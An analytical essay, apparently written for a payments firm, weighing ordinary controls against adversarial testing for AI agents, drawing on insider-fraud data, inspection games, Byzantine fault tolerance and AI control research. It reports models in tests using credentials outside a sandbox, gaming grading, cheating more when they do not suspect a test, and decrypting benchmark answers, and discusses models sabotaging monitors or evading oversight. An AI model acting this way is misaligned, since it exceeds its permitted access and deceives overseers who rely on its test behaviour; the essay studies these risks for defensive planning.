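In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025), Shlegeris distinguishes two kinds of security work. Facebook has far too many users to supervise, so it protects itself from them with automated limits that should hold whatever a user types. Its engineers need much wider access, so the company relies on colleagues to approve sensitive commands and review code. This takes human labour, but there are far fewer engineers than users. Engineers also get few chances to practise attacks, since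 a company can fire those it catches or have them arrested.

Shlegeris expects models that work inside AI companies to combine the difficulties of guarding against engineers and guarding against users. They will need broad access, as engineers do, and they will outnumber the people guarding against them, as users do. He adds that defenders also have advantages. For example, the company can control what information reaches a model, whereas employees go home and talk to whomever they like.

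Several readers with a background in corporate IT disputed the point about access. One guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit of AI with no more than 20% of the access. Another pointed out that most software companies deny their developers full control of live systems, even though granting it would speed up the work. Shlegeris himself says he is not sure models will need such wide access.

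Whether an integrator needs adversarial testing depends on the model's job. In reconciliation and fraud review, Millrace gives the model a short list of permitted actions with fixed limits on each, much as Facebook does with a user. Code maintenance is closer to what worries Shlegeris, because a software change can affect anything the software touches and the main safeguard is an engineer reading the code. If Millrace could run only one adversarial test, it should probably test the controls on code maintenance.

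### Person and model compared

| Point | Person with access | AI model with access | Easier to guard against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Identity, record, work history, references | Developer's documents, test results, reputation | Unclear |
| Motive | Often money trouble or a grievance, which colleagues may notice | Goals nobody intended, or an outsider's manipulation; no agreed warning signs | Person |
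| Speed | Works at a pace colleagues can follow | Can take many actions before anyone looks | Person |
| Copies | Each employee is a separate individual, and most are honest | Every copy may have the same fault | Person |
| Logging | Has a private life the employer cannot watch | The firm can record everything the model does on its systems | Model |
| Repeatable testing | Expensive, legally restricted, and the person remembers it | Cheap, and the tester can erase the model's memory | Model |
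| Dismissal | The firm removes one person | The firm can disable an account, but has to suspect every copy | Person |

The table gives the person the advantage on more points, but the points are not equally important. Copies may matter most, because they undermine separation of duties. Redwood Research argues that it is very unlikely that even a tenth of a company's employees are spies, so a colleague chosen at random to review a spy's work will probably be honest. But a second copy of a misaligned model may well be misaligned too. At Millrace, people approve the model's changes, so separation of duties still works. It would lose much of its value if the company saved money by letting one copy of the model approve another's changes.

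Dismissal is also harder when all of a company's agents run on one model. A reader of Shlegeris's post compared 100 human developers with 100 such agents. If one developer keeps installing dangerous code, the company can fire that person and lose 1% of its workforce, but any remedy for the model affects all 100 agents. In *Control & Computer Security* (2025), Shlegeris told Steve Kelly, a retired FBI agent, that a company that comes to distrust its model would find it hard to "simultaneously fire everybody".

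The faster a model acts, the more harm it can do before a person responds. At an industry event in December 2026, a technology chief at the security firm Appgate warned that staff who investigate alerts by hand may be too slow to prevent theft by an agent. He also said that many deployments lack separate identities for agents and a quick way to disable them, according to MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*. Appgate is developing an automatic kill switch, so it stands to gain from the warning. Millrace's duty manager can disable the model's accounts within minutes, but the model could do a lot before then.

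Logging helps a firm defend against a model only if the firm does it. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access in the age of AI* cites a bulletin from a US defence counterintelligence agency in which 44% of surveyed organisations could see little or nothing of what their AI agents were doing. Those organisations lack one of the few advantages they could have over a model, and they could gain it with ordinary controls.

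Repeatable testing is the advantage that matters most to control researchers. Kelly said that investigators need good reason to suspect someone before they try a sting operation, partly because of the risk of entrapment, and that stings cost a lot. Neither he nor Shlegeris thought an employer could reasonably run one on employees at random. A model has no such legal protection, and one set of tests can inform decisions about every copy. Shlegeris compared a model to an employee who lives for a million years and could reasonably be tested for 1,000 of them. Redwood Research argues that catching a model even once is also unusually informative, because researchers can then run follow-up experiments on it, whereas after one spy is caught the others may stay hidden.

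The comparison with human insiders supports adversarial testing in two ways. Some controls that work on people, such as requiring a colleague's second signature, may fail when models provide both signatures. Models can also be tested in ways that would be too expensive or improper with employees.

### When the model is far more capable than its overseers

Some people think this dispute is about the wrong models, because neither ordinary controls nor adversarially tested ones will hold once a model is much more capable than its overseers. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and argue that a superintelligence, an AI too clever for its makers to understand or control, would inevitably lead to doom.

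Paul Christiano, who co-invented a widely used method of training models on human feedback, sees a reasonable chance that within a year developers will build models that people would have "very little chance" of controlling (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). In lectures that 80,000 Hours republished as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argued that none of the available fixes for misbehaving models is dependable yet. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until their security, governance and risk management are ready.

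Some quantitative evidence supports the worry about a gap in ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) models oversight as a set of games between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI system. It rates general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap makes the stronger player roughly a ten-to-one favourite. It then estimates how often oversight would succeed at that gap if trusted models oversaw stronger ones, which then oversaw the next.

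| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, about flaws planted in software | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the system under oversight is even stronger. But these games test an overseer's judgement, and a firm can also limit spending, keep backups and choose not to use the model for a task. The estimates are a good reason to doubt human review of a much more capable model, but a weaker reason to doubt a fixed cap on payments.

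Supporters of control research accept part of this. In the discussion of *The Case Against AI Control Research*, one of them quotes control researchers' own statement that control cannot ensure safety with "wildly superintelligent" models, because it depends on a small enough gap between a model and its overseers. Supporters reply that control can give developers more time. If developers can work safely with models of roughly human ability, they can use those models to help solve the harder problem of aligning stronger ones.

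Wentworth (2025) disputes how much that time is worth. He thinks the greater danger is that early models will produce alignment research that looks sound but is wrong, and that developers will rely on it when they build something far more powerful. This could happen without scheming, so controls against scheming would not help. Shlegeris answered that stopping early models from escaping or sabotaging research still seems clearly worthwhile, and that he was unconvinced it should get less than about 20% of the effort spent on AI safety. Other readers worried that control could hide the underlying problem, or that companies would use the time and the controlled models to build stronger AI faster. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris still disagreed about how serious a problem scheming by early models would be, and had not properly debated the question.

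An integrator such as Millrace can buy time in a more modest way, because it does not have to adopt every new model. If it has evidence of how its controls perform against each version, it can keep the old model or restrict the new one's access when the controls fail. This depends on the tests revealing what a model can do. Redwood Research warns that a scheming model might have superhuman abilities its developer does not know about, because it held back when people tried to measure them.

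## What a deliberate adversary changes in the arithmetic

Control researchers hold that a control's success against mistakes is poor evidence that it will succeed against subversion. Whether a control catches a single action does not depend on the motive behind it. But to know how well the control works across many possible actions, a firm has to weight them by how often each will occur, and a deliberate adversary can change those frequencies.

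### Average and worst-case detection

Suppose a control faces two kinds of harmful action. Kind A makes up 95% of past cases, and the control catches 99% of them. Kind B makes up the other 5%, and the control catches only 20%. The average detection rate is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.9505,

or about 95%. If the harmful actions are accidents, and accidents keep arriving in the same proportions, this is the right figure to use. An actor who can choose will pick kind B every time and face a detection rate of 20%. The share of attempts that get through rises from about 5% to 80%, although nobody has touched the control.

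A malicious actor produces this result only if it knows which kind is B. If it picks B with probability q, the detection rate is 0.99 − 0.79q, or about 60% for an actor that picks B half the time. A malicious actor that knows nothing about the controls is no harder to catch than a careless one if its actions happen to resemble ordinary accidents. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how much a model could learn about the controls around it.

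The number of steps matters too. If the harm takes ten actions of kind B, and the control has an independent 20% chance of catching each, the chance that all ten get through is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. This is a good reason to cap the size of each action, as many firms already do. But the chances may not be independent, because reviewers who do not know what kind B looks like may miss all ten.

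Whether a firm measures average or worst-case detection also affects how it spends its money. Raising detection of kind A from 99% to 99.9% adds almost 0.9 percentage points to the average, while raising detection of kind B from 20% to 30% adds only 0.5. A firm that looks at averages will prefer the first improvement, which does nothing against an actor who chooses B.

Preparing for a deliberate adversary can mean catching fewer honest errors, however. For example, a firm has two departments that produce equal amounts of paperwork, and 95% of honest errors occur in the first. Its auditor has time to read half of all the paperwork and spots every error or theft in what she reads. If she reads everything from the first department, she catches 95% of honest errors but misses any thief in the second. If she reads a random half from each, she has a 50% chance of catching a thief in either department,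 but she misses half of the honest errors instead of 5%. Unless thieves are fairly common or do much more damage than errors, the firm is better off with the first plan.

### The audit rate that deters

An audit can also prevent harm by deterring violations. Game theorists study this with the inspection game. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes it as a model of an inspector checking that another party, the inspectee, follows the rules. The inspectee may benefit from breaking them, and the inspector usually cannot check everything.

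Let G be the inspectee's gain from a violation that escapes detection, and P the penalty for one that does not. The inspector audits with probability p, and an audit detects a violation with probability d, so the overall chance of detection is pd. If detection also costs the violator the gain, the expected payoff from a violation is

(1 − pd)G − pdP.

Complying pays zero. The inspectee is indifferent when the two are equal, which happens when G = pd(G + P), or

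p = G / (d(G + P)).

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the same formula in different notation. Auditing more often than the formula requires deters an inspectee that weighs gains against losses in this way. The table shows the required rate for three penalties and three levels of detection.

| Penalty | Audit always detects (d = 1) | Audit detects half (d = 0.5) | Audit detects a fifth (d = 0.2) |
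|---|---|---|---|
| P = 9G | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| P = G | 50% | 100% | No rate is high enough |
| P = 0 | 100% | No rate is high enough | No rate is high enough |

If the formula gives an audit rate above 100%, no amount of auditing is enough to deter the inspectee. Kolokoltsov and colleagues note that analysts often rule this case out by assuming that dP is greater than (1 − d)G, meaning that an inspectee certain to be audited would rather comply. This is a strong assumption when the control is weak. At a detection rate of 20%, the penalty has to exceed four times the gain before even a universal audit deters anyone. With no penalty, the inspector has to audit everything and catch every violation, and even then the inspectee loses nothing by trying.

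The inspector's behaviour can change as well. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) re-examines the classical version of the game, in which an inspection has a cost and catching a violator brings the inspector a reward. At equilibrium, the violation rate is the cost divided by the reward. If an inspection costs £100 and a catch is worth £1,000, 10% of inspectees will break the rules, however heavy the penalty. A heavier penalty makes inspections less necessary, so inspectors do fewer until violations are as attractive as before. George Tsebelis, who brought the game into the study of crime, used the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating such an opponent as a fixed feature of nature.

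This result depends on the model. In the version Kolokoltsov and colleagues use, the inspector collects the fine, so a larger fine makes inspecting more worthwhile and lowers the violation rate. Ishikawa and Fontanari found that penalties also matter in finite populations whose members copy more successful peers. In their simulations, crime was suppressed both by very heavy penalties and by penalties barely larger than the gain from the crime, while moderate penalties did worst. A firm auditing a single model has little in common with a population of citizens and police officers copying one another, so this finding is probably of limited use to the firm.

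A more useful result for firms, from *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), is that an inspector who can commit in advance to a random plan will get lawful behaviour for as long as inspections remain. People find this commitment difficult because an audit team is tempted to do less after a quiet year. Software can keep selecting cases at a fixed random rate regardless. The inspectee in this game can count the inspector's visits, and so knows when none remain. If a firm uses up its quota of audits by November, nothing deters violations in December. Selecting each case independently avoids this problem.

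### What a penalty could mean for a model

For an employee, P might include dismissal, prosecution and a ruined reputation. For a model, P is above zero only if the model expects detection to have some consequence that its goals give it reason to avoid. The obvious candidates are that the firm withdraws the model's access or that the developer retrains it.

Whether these would deter a misaligned model depends on what it is trying to achieve. If it needs months of access, losing that access could outweigh the gain from any one violation, and P would be large. If one action is enough, or the developer is about to replace the model anyway, P is close to zero, as it might be for an employee on their last day. The threat also has to be credible, and a capable model might consider how hard it would be for the firm to withdraw every copy at once.

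Firms cannot reliably measure G or P for a model, so a cautious firm would assume that P is zero. The table shows that it cannot then rely on random audits for deterrence.

Audits can still limit the damage. Suppose the firm audits a fraction p of actions, an audit of a violation detects it with probability d, and the firm disables the model at the first detection. On average, (1 − pd)/pd violations get through before then. With a 10% audit rate, that is nine violations if detection is perfect and 49 if each audit has a 20% chance of detecting a violation. If each action is capped at £1,000, the average loss is at most £9,000 in the first case and £49,000 in the second, whatever the model's goals. A risk manager can compare those figures with the amount the firm is willing to lose. But the figures hold only if each audit result arrives before the next violation, and a fast model could act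 many times before a review the following day.

### Crashed machines and lying machines

Computer engineers keep a service running when machines fail by running copies of it, called replicas, on several machines. The number of replicas they need depends on how the machines might fail, which gives them a precise way to compare accidental failure with something worse.

The easier case is a crash, in which a machine stops. Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explains why a service needs 2f + 1 replicas to survive f crashes. The service must be able to proceed without a response from f replicas, since those may have crashed. But they may only be slow, and f of the replicas that did respond could crash later. At least f + 1 replicas must therefore record each request, so that at least one with the record survives. Adding the f that may not respond gives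 2f + 1.

In the harder case, called a Byzantine fault, a faulty replica can do anything, such as send different answers to different machines or appear to accept a change and then discard it. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, show that tolerating f such faults requires at least 3f + 1 replicas. With n replicas, the service must again proceed after n − f responses, but this time f of those responses may be false, which leaves n − 2f honest ones. The honest responses must outnumber the false ones, so n − 2f must be greater than f, which means n must be greater than 3f.

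| Faulty replicas to tolerate | Replicas needed if they only crash | Replicas needed if they may do anything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 | 21 | 31 |

Both counts assume an asynchronous network, in which there is no way to tell whether a silent machine has failed or is just slow. They also assume that no single cause disables or corrupts more than f replicas at once.

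The 3f + 1 figure predates this work and first appeared under different assumptions. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. In the simplest case, there are a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell which of the other two is lying. The commander may be loyal, and a loyal commander must be obeyed, so he has to attack. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who did receive an order to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

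A third lieutenant solves the problem, because the lieutenants can then compare what they heard and follow the majority. In general, coping with m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues assumed that every message arrives unaltered, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that the generals can tell when a message is missing, but the sender can still write anything in a message.

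If the generals can also sign their messages in a way nobody can forge, the one-third limit disappears and any number of traitors is tolerable. The lieutenants can catch a commander who signs two conflicting orders by comparing them. Castro and Liskov's system also uses signatures, but it still needs 3f + 1 replicas because a missing message on its network doesn't prove that the sender is faulty. The number of extra replicas needed to tolerate liars therefore depends on what else the engineers can guarantee.

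In discussing signatures, Lamport and colleagues give an even clearer example of how intent changes a control. A machine could sign a message, written as a number, by multiplying it by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by some large power of two, P. The chance that a randomly malfunctioning machine would produce a valid signature is about 1 in P, which engineers can make as small as they like. If a "malicious intelligence" guides the faulty machine, that probability is no longer relevant, and designing the signature becomes a problem in cryptography. Someone who had seen a signed message could often work out the secret number with simple arithmetic. The scheme is therefore nearly useless against an attacker, and no record of past accidents would reveal this weakness.

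Protection against arbitrary (Byzantine) faults can add fairly little overhead. Lamport and colleagues thought the overhead was inherently high, but in 1999 Castro and Liskov built a file system that tolerated such faults and ran only 3% slower than a standard one without replicas. Liskov's group had deliberately ignored Byzantine faults in the 1980s, because crashes were common and easier to handle, and took them up in the late 1990s, when malicious attacks had become a recognised problem. A skeptic could reasonably propose that AI work also start with ordinary failures and turn to malicious behaviour later.

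A firm cannot use these counts to work out how many AI reviewers it needs, because they apply only to deterministic replicas, meaning that honest ones given the same requests in the same order always produce the same result. Two honest AI reviewers may disagree about whether a payment looks fraudulent, so disagreement between them is weaker evidence of a fault than disagreement between replicas.

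### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts have argued about whether intent invalidates their methods since long before anyone applied those methods to language models. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) grew out of the study of nuclear reactor accidents. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a form of it for terrorism, in which

risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequence.

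Barry Ezell and colleagues defended PRA in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different in this respect from an earthquake or an engineering failure. They called expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to the analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they are too hard. He chooses the third, so the ranking is wrong because he saw it. A different attacker might pick whichever attack the experts think is most likely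 to succeed, and then almost any ranking would come true.

Keeping the analysis secret does not fully solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker chooses between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender does nothing. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

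Conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should put everything into B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. Then 40% of the time he learns that it would fail and tries A instead. Protecting only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting lightly against both saves 576,000. The same figures give the expected deaths for three kinds of attacker:

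| Defence | Attacker learns nothing new | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns whether each would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The last column follows Brown and Cox in assuming that the attacker picks A if both plans would work. If the defender knows that the attacker cannot do research, conventional analysis gives the right answer. If the defender is unsure whether the attacker can, light protection against both is the safer choice, because its worst result is much less bad. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of reasoning, called robust optimisation, in which the defender considers every set of probabilities consistent with what it knows and picks the defence whose worst expected result is least bad.

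Past data can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox invent a record in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, which makes type A look like the weak spot. But nearly all the type A attackers were skilled, and nearly all the type B attackers were unskilled. At each skill level, type B was about twice as likely to succeed. If the defender strengthened its defenses against A and the attackers switched to B, they would succeed about twice as often. A firm's loss record has the same limitation, since it shows only what past fraudsters chose to do with the skills they had.

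Ezell wrote to the journal that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that "simple toy examples" do not show that the alternative methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

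Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but a counterexample shows only that a method can fail, not how often it fails or how much harm results. Ezell's objection about scale therefore still has some force. Brown and Cox also recognise that analysts could use decision trees or game trees to model what an attacker might learn. They object to assigning a probability to the attack while leaving out the attacker's decision.

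The earlier break-even figure of 1% a year, for a £50,000 measure against a £5 million loss, assumes that blocking one route to a loss does not lead to a loss by another. Suppose an adversary blocked by the measure turns to a second route, where it can cause a loss of £3 million. The measure then saves only £2 million, and the break-even chance rises to 2.5%. Allowing for adversaries can therefore weaken the case for a particular safeguard, including one that control researchers might recommend.

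### Methods that risk managers already have

None of this mathematics is new, and a skeptic can fairly say that risk management already includes much of it. The most familiar example is the stress scenario, in which a bank tests whether it could survive a severe but plausible event without needing to know the event's probability. Threat-led penetration testing goes further by letting a human adversary choose the targets freely. Brown and Cox themselves recommend something similar to stress scenarios, and report that the US military assesses infrastructure by asking how its operators would respond to worst-case attacks.

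Audit planning has accounted for strategic opponents for decades. Research on inspection games began with arms control in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. According to Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the method in that survey assumes that a violator will use whichever procedure is hardest to detect. The inspector fixes an acceptable rate of false alarms and then chooses the test most likely to detect that procedure. Control researchers ask for this same worst-case standard.

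*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a company that holds personal data and has 20 controls. An auditor inspects 8 of them and has an 80% chance of spotting a deficiency in any control she inspects. Her chance of finding a particular deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one audit, and about 69% over three annual audits. By the inspection-game formula, one such audit would deter the company from leaving a control deficient only if the penalty were more than about twice the gain.

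*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends automated checks to raise the detection rate, and more frequent inspection of the controls most likely to be deficient. Better detection has a limited effect here, because even a perfect check of 8 controls finds a given deficiency only 40% of the time. Inspecting the most likely controls more often works well against carelessness, but a company that knows the auditor's priorities may move its deficiencies to other controls unless every control keeps a reasonable chance of inspection.

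These methods exist, but that does not mean most firms use them. A firm that samples transactions at random already does something an inspection-game theorist would approve of, perhaps without having calculated the sampling rate. But it still needs a value for d, the chance that its reviewers would spot a violation someone was trying to hide. It cannot get that value from its record of honest mistakes, but it could get a better estimate by planting disguised violations and counting how many the reviewers find, which is a modest form of adversarial testing.

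In *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014), William Young and Nancy Leveson take the skeptic's side on a broader question, arguing that safety engineers, who deal mainly with accidents, and security engineers, who deal with attacks, should use one method. Analysts begin with the losses the organisation cannot accept and work back to the system states that could lead to them. They then identify the commands that could put the system into such a state and the limits that would prevent this. They consider intent only at the end, when they ask why someone or something might give a harmful command.

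One of Young and Leveson's examples is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant by interfering with their speed. A centrifuge that spins too fast will break whether the cause is an operator's mistake, a software bug or an attack, and a mechanical speed limit protects it in all three cases. A cap on payments similarly limits losses from any of these causes.

The method is less decisive for controls that depend on information. Stuxnet also fed the operators normal-looking readings while it did damage. An engineer can protect against a faulty gauge by adding a second one, because two gauges rarely fail the same way by chance. The second gauge helps against an attacker only if the attacker cannot falsify both, and the engineer has to test that separately.

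## How often people and models abuse trusted access

How much a firm should spend guarding against a deliberate adversary depends on how likely it is to have one inside and how much damage that adversary could do despite the firm's existing controls. Investigators have thirty years of employee fraud cases to draw on. The evidence about AI models is much newer and comes mostly from tests, many run by the models' own developers.

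### Fraud by employees

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, conducts a survey every two years on occupational fraud, in which people enrich themselves by misusing their employer's money or other assets. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, but a few very large frauds raised the mean to $1,457,000.

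The typical fraud went on for 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, with a median loss of $40,000. The 5% that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1,115,000.

The sample is not representative, mainly because ACFE asked each examiner for the single largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. This inflates the losses and probably also the typical duration, since bigger frauds tend to run longer. But ACFE accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who did it, so the sample misses the best-hidden frauds, some of which may have run for decades. Nobody knows how far these biases cancel out.

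The survey also cannot show how common fraud is, because it does not count the employees who never steal. The examiners estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, but that is professional opinion rather than a calculation from the cases.

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. No other method, including automated monitoring of transactions, accounted for more than 5%. Just over half of the tips came from employees, so employee tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Employees often had something to notice, since 84% of the culprits showed at least one warning sign, most commonly living beyond their means. A firm whose model was misdirecting money would lose most of those clues. It would still get tips from customers and suppliers, who provided about a third of all tips, because a shop that Millrace underpays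 will complain whether a clerk or a model is responsible.

Nearly half of the cases involved more than one person.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months |

Groups of three or more took almost six times as much as people acting alone, in the same amount of time. ACFE suggests that people working together get past controls more easily, although large opportunities may also attract more participants. Some of the partners were suppliers or customers rather than colleagues, but the figures are still a reason for caution about separation of duties, which works only while the second person is honest.

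### How much the controls helped

For each of 18 controls, ACFE also compared victims that had the control with victims that did not. Median losses were lower with every control, by 37% on average. The table shows five of the controls.

| Control | Victims that had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Months to detection with it | Months to detection without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
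| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 | 18 |
| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 | 16 |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 | 16 |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 | 18 |
| Hotline for reporting | 73% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 | 17 |

A code of conduct probably doesn't halve losses by itself. Organisations that have one are probably better run in other ways, and this must also explain some of the difference in the other rows. But the survey included only victims of fraud, so the comparison misses the benefit to firms whose controls prevented it altogether.

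The figures support a moderate version of the skeptic's position. Ordinary controls very likely reduce losses, and many firms do not use them. Examiners blamed a third of the frauds mainly on missing controls and another 18% on a lack of management review. But in 19% of cases somebody overrode existing controls, and the typical fraud still lasted eight months at firms that carried out surprise audits.

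Taking eight months to find a thief may be tolerable when the thief is a person, because someone acting alone typically took about $4,600 a month. Millrace's fraud-review account could release a lone thief's entire $55,000 in one day, in fewer than 60 payments that were all within its limits. Finding a thief in eight months instead of sixteen would make little difference to a loss that fast.

Millrace's own controls are much faster than that. If the model wrongly released 60 payments, the chance that at least one would be in the analysts' daily 5% sample is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. An analyst would still have to recognise it as wrong, and by then the money might be abroad. But the daily ceiling of £400,000 would limit the loss in the meantime.

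### What developers found when they tested models

Developers have tests in which a model gets a chance to misbehave, but nobody has a collection of 2,402 cases of models abusing their access at work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one of the larger tests. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program away from other systems. It had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks had no solution inside it, so a well-behaved model would have to leave most of them undone. Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files outside the sandbox.

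| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

With 1,800 scenarios, chance alone could move a rate of about 3% by 0.8 percentage points in either direction, which is enough to explain the gap between the last two models. The drop from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance. That drop matters to ordinary firms because Fable 5.2, the version on general sale, is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards against misuse.

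In June 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as very low. It raised the rating to low for Mythos 5.1, because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. It also rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low. Mythos 5 therefore had a better rating than a later model, even though it went outside its sandbox in 39% of scenarios and the later model did so in 3.1%. The ratings reflect Anthropic's judgement about catastrophic harm, including how sure it is, and do not measure how often a model fails.

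Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases the rating on eight main claims. Two of them are that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that if one did, catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Anthropic is evidently more confident that its models are not severely misaligned than that its safeguards would contain one that was. A skeptic who says that controls work whatever the model's goals is claiming more for them than Anthropic does, at least for catastrophes.

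Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic considered some of its supporting claims weaker for the new model because the model was more capable, including at acting covertly. Anthropic held that its conclusions had enough other support. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of AI developers, tentatively agreed that the risk was still low.

Similarly, Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes an example of such a temptation from earlier tests on Gemini 3 models. The model reviews a series of software changes, one of which upgrades the system that detects scheming. A misaligned model would have a reason to find an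 excuse to reverse the upgrade.

A clean result is more reassuring when it covers more tests. If a model never misbehaves in n independent tests, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is 1% after 300 clean tests and 0.1% after 3,000. At Millrace, where the model reviews 3,000 payments a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean three bad decisions a day.

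A model that does not sabotage its monitors may still be able to do so. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out that Argon, without extra safeguards, was approaching the level of stealth at which a model might evade human oversight. This makes the tests of temptation very important, because they are evidence that Argon would not use such an ability if it had it.

### When a model suspects a test

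These results are useful only if a model behaves in real use as it does in a test. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Models can suspect they are being tested without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic also looked for signs of this suspicion in the model's internal workings. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored the evidence. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post's main complaint is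 that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by another pseudonymous writer, peralice (2026), suggests that the effect can be large. Given a task with an obvious chance to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But they fit a troubling pattern, because Fable 5.2 had also looked almost perfectly honest on most of a wider set of temptation tests, and then cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grading system.

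Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3.1% of all tests, recognises a share s of them, and behaves perfectly in the ones it recognises. Its rate in the remaining tests is then

3.1% / (1 − s).

If Mythos 5.2 recognises 43% of the tests, the rate in the others is 5.4%, which is still low. If it recognises 90%, the rate is 31%. Neither rate is an estimate for the model, because the 43% figure comes from a different set of tests and counts only cases in which suspicion affected a choice. But they show that moderate test awareness would not overturn Anthropic's finding, though near-universal awareness could.

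Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised that it was taking a web research test and decrypted the answers. A reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* notes that awareness of being tested made models act more safely in some runs and less safely in others, where they concluded that the test measured their ability to deceive. A model that acted less safely for this reason might behave better in real work than it did in the test.

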